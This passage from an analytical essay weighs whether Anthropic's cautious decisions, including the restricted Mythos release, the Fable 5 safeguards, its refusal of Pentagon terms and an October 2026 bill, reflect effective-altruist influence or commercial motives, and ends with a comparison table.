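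Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The delay also helped Anthropic commercially. It brought a great deal of publicity, gave important customers something their competitors lacked, and kept the model away from companies that might have trained their own models on its answers. If computing power was scarce, a small group of users was also easier to serve. But a company that wanted only to ration an expensive model could have raised the price, and would have had little reason to give away up to $100 million of use. That sum is small compared with Anthropic's revenue, and the credits probably cost it less than their face value to provide.

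The safeguards on Fable 5 are better evidence that Anthropic's caution was not pure marketing, because they annoyed paying customers after the company had already benefited from the publicity. Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a Permanent Underclass*. One developer called the model "completely unusable right now". Anthropic had also made Fable 5 worse at some AI research without telling users. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that after an outcry, the company made the model openly refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model. That restriction could slow competitors as well as dangerous progress.

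Nobody from the movement is known to have demanded the restriction on Mythos Preview in particular. Its members had argued for years that companies should control access to dangerous models, but computer-security specialists have a similar custom. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker before publishing it. A security-minded company that had never heard of effective altruism might well have done what Anthropic did.

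### The Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. It later asked for assurances that officials would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the government refused any restrictions. When Anthropic still insisted on these limits in February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

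Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

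The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, which Anthropic could easily do without. The designation put more revenue at risk, because companies that work for the Pentagon might have to stop using Claude in that work. Officials had threatened the designation before Anthropic's final refusal, so its managers could foresee the danger. Within days of the refusal, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter of support. Managers might have hoped for some goodwill, but they could not have counted on enough to outweigh a long fight with the government.

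Refusing the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance was probably Anthropic's clearest sacrifice, but its connection to effective altruism is weak, because someone could refuse on these grounds without the movement's reasoning. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and human-rights groups had campaigned against them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Civil-liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance since long before effective altruism existed. The AI-safety community does share some of these concerns. One of its non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, published a well-known open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, and some effective altruists worry that AI will help a few people seize power.

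Anthropic also did not object to military work as such. Perrigo found that some of its employees had security clearances by 2024, and Clark was urging Congress not to underestimate China. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable, and did not rule them out in the future. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the administration broke with Anthropic, and said the agreement contained similar limits. The two companies therefore claimed much the same principles, but differed in what they would accept as a guarantee and how much they would risk to get it.

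### The bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Wiblin criticised this bill because the government would have to prove an imminent risk in court before it could stop a model. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported, and it would not have required organisations that test models to have a licence. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on overriding state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

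The bill is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause. The company had argued that it could not accept a costly limit alone because its competitors would overtake it. A federal law would bind its American competitors too. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund had already written in the spring that the company, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for strong regulation.

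Anthropic can answer that Republicans controlled Congress in October and that a weak law would be better than none. It also supported the stricter of the two bills in Massachusetts. But in 2024 it had already asked California's legislators to cut back the parts of a safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state act before any harm had occurred. Both times it preferred a law that would leave companies free to release a model until the danger was almost certain, as would a company that wanted to avoid interruptions to its sales.

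### Which decisions each view struggles to explain

| Cautious decision | Loss managers could foresee | Link to the movement's aims | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back Claude, 2022 | Uncertain, possibly large | Strong | About half a year |
| Promising to pause, 2023 | None at first, later very large | Strong | 29 months |
| Filtering requests about biological weapons, 2025 | Moderate | Strong | Still in force in July 2026 |
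| Restricting Mythos Preview, 2026 | Moderate | Some | Two months for the public; longer for the least restricted version |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Small contract, serious wider risk | Weak | Unresolved in November 2026 |

Anthropic gave up the forms of caution that would have let a rival overtake it, including the delay of Claude, the reported policy against advancing the frontier and the promise to pause. It kept the filters and its terms for the Pentagon, which cost money but left it free to build better models. A determination to stay among the leaders explains this pattern better than profit in the narrow sense, since the company did accept losses. An ambitious business would have that aim, and so would people who believe that the most careful developer should be in front.

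Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest decision to explain by commercial incentives, since its managers knew that the government might punish the company and that a competitor was ready to take its place. But the refusal is weak evidence of the movement's influence, because many people outside the movement shared the principles at stake. The delay of Claude in 2022 is better evidence. It was consistent with what the AI-safety community wanted, and Anthropic got no publicity for it at the time and gave up a real commercial opportunity, though nobody knew how valuable it was.

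The October bill is harder to reconcile with the influence view than the end of the promise to pause. Karnofsky's reason for dropping the promise was that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone, which a sincere believer could accept. That reason does not apply to a law that covers the company's main competitors.

Defenders of the acceleration view have to explain why Anthropic, which the movement's supporters had largely funded, kept a finished chatbot off the market. They can reply that the delay gained three months at most, whereas that funding may have brought Anthropic's growth forward by about a year.
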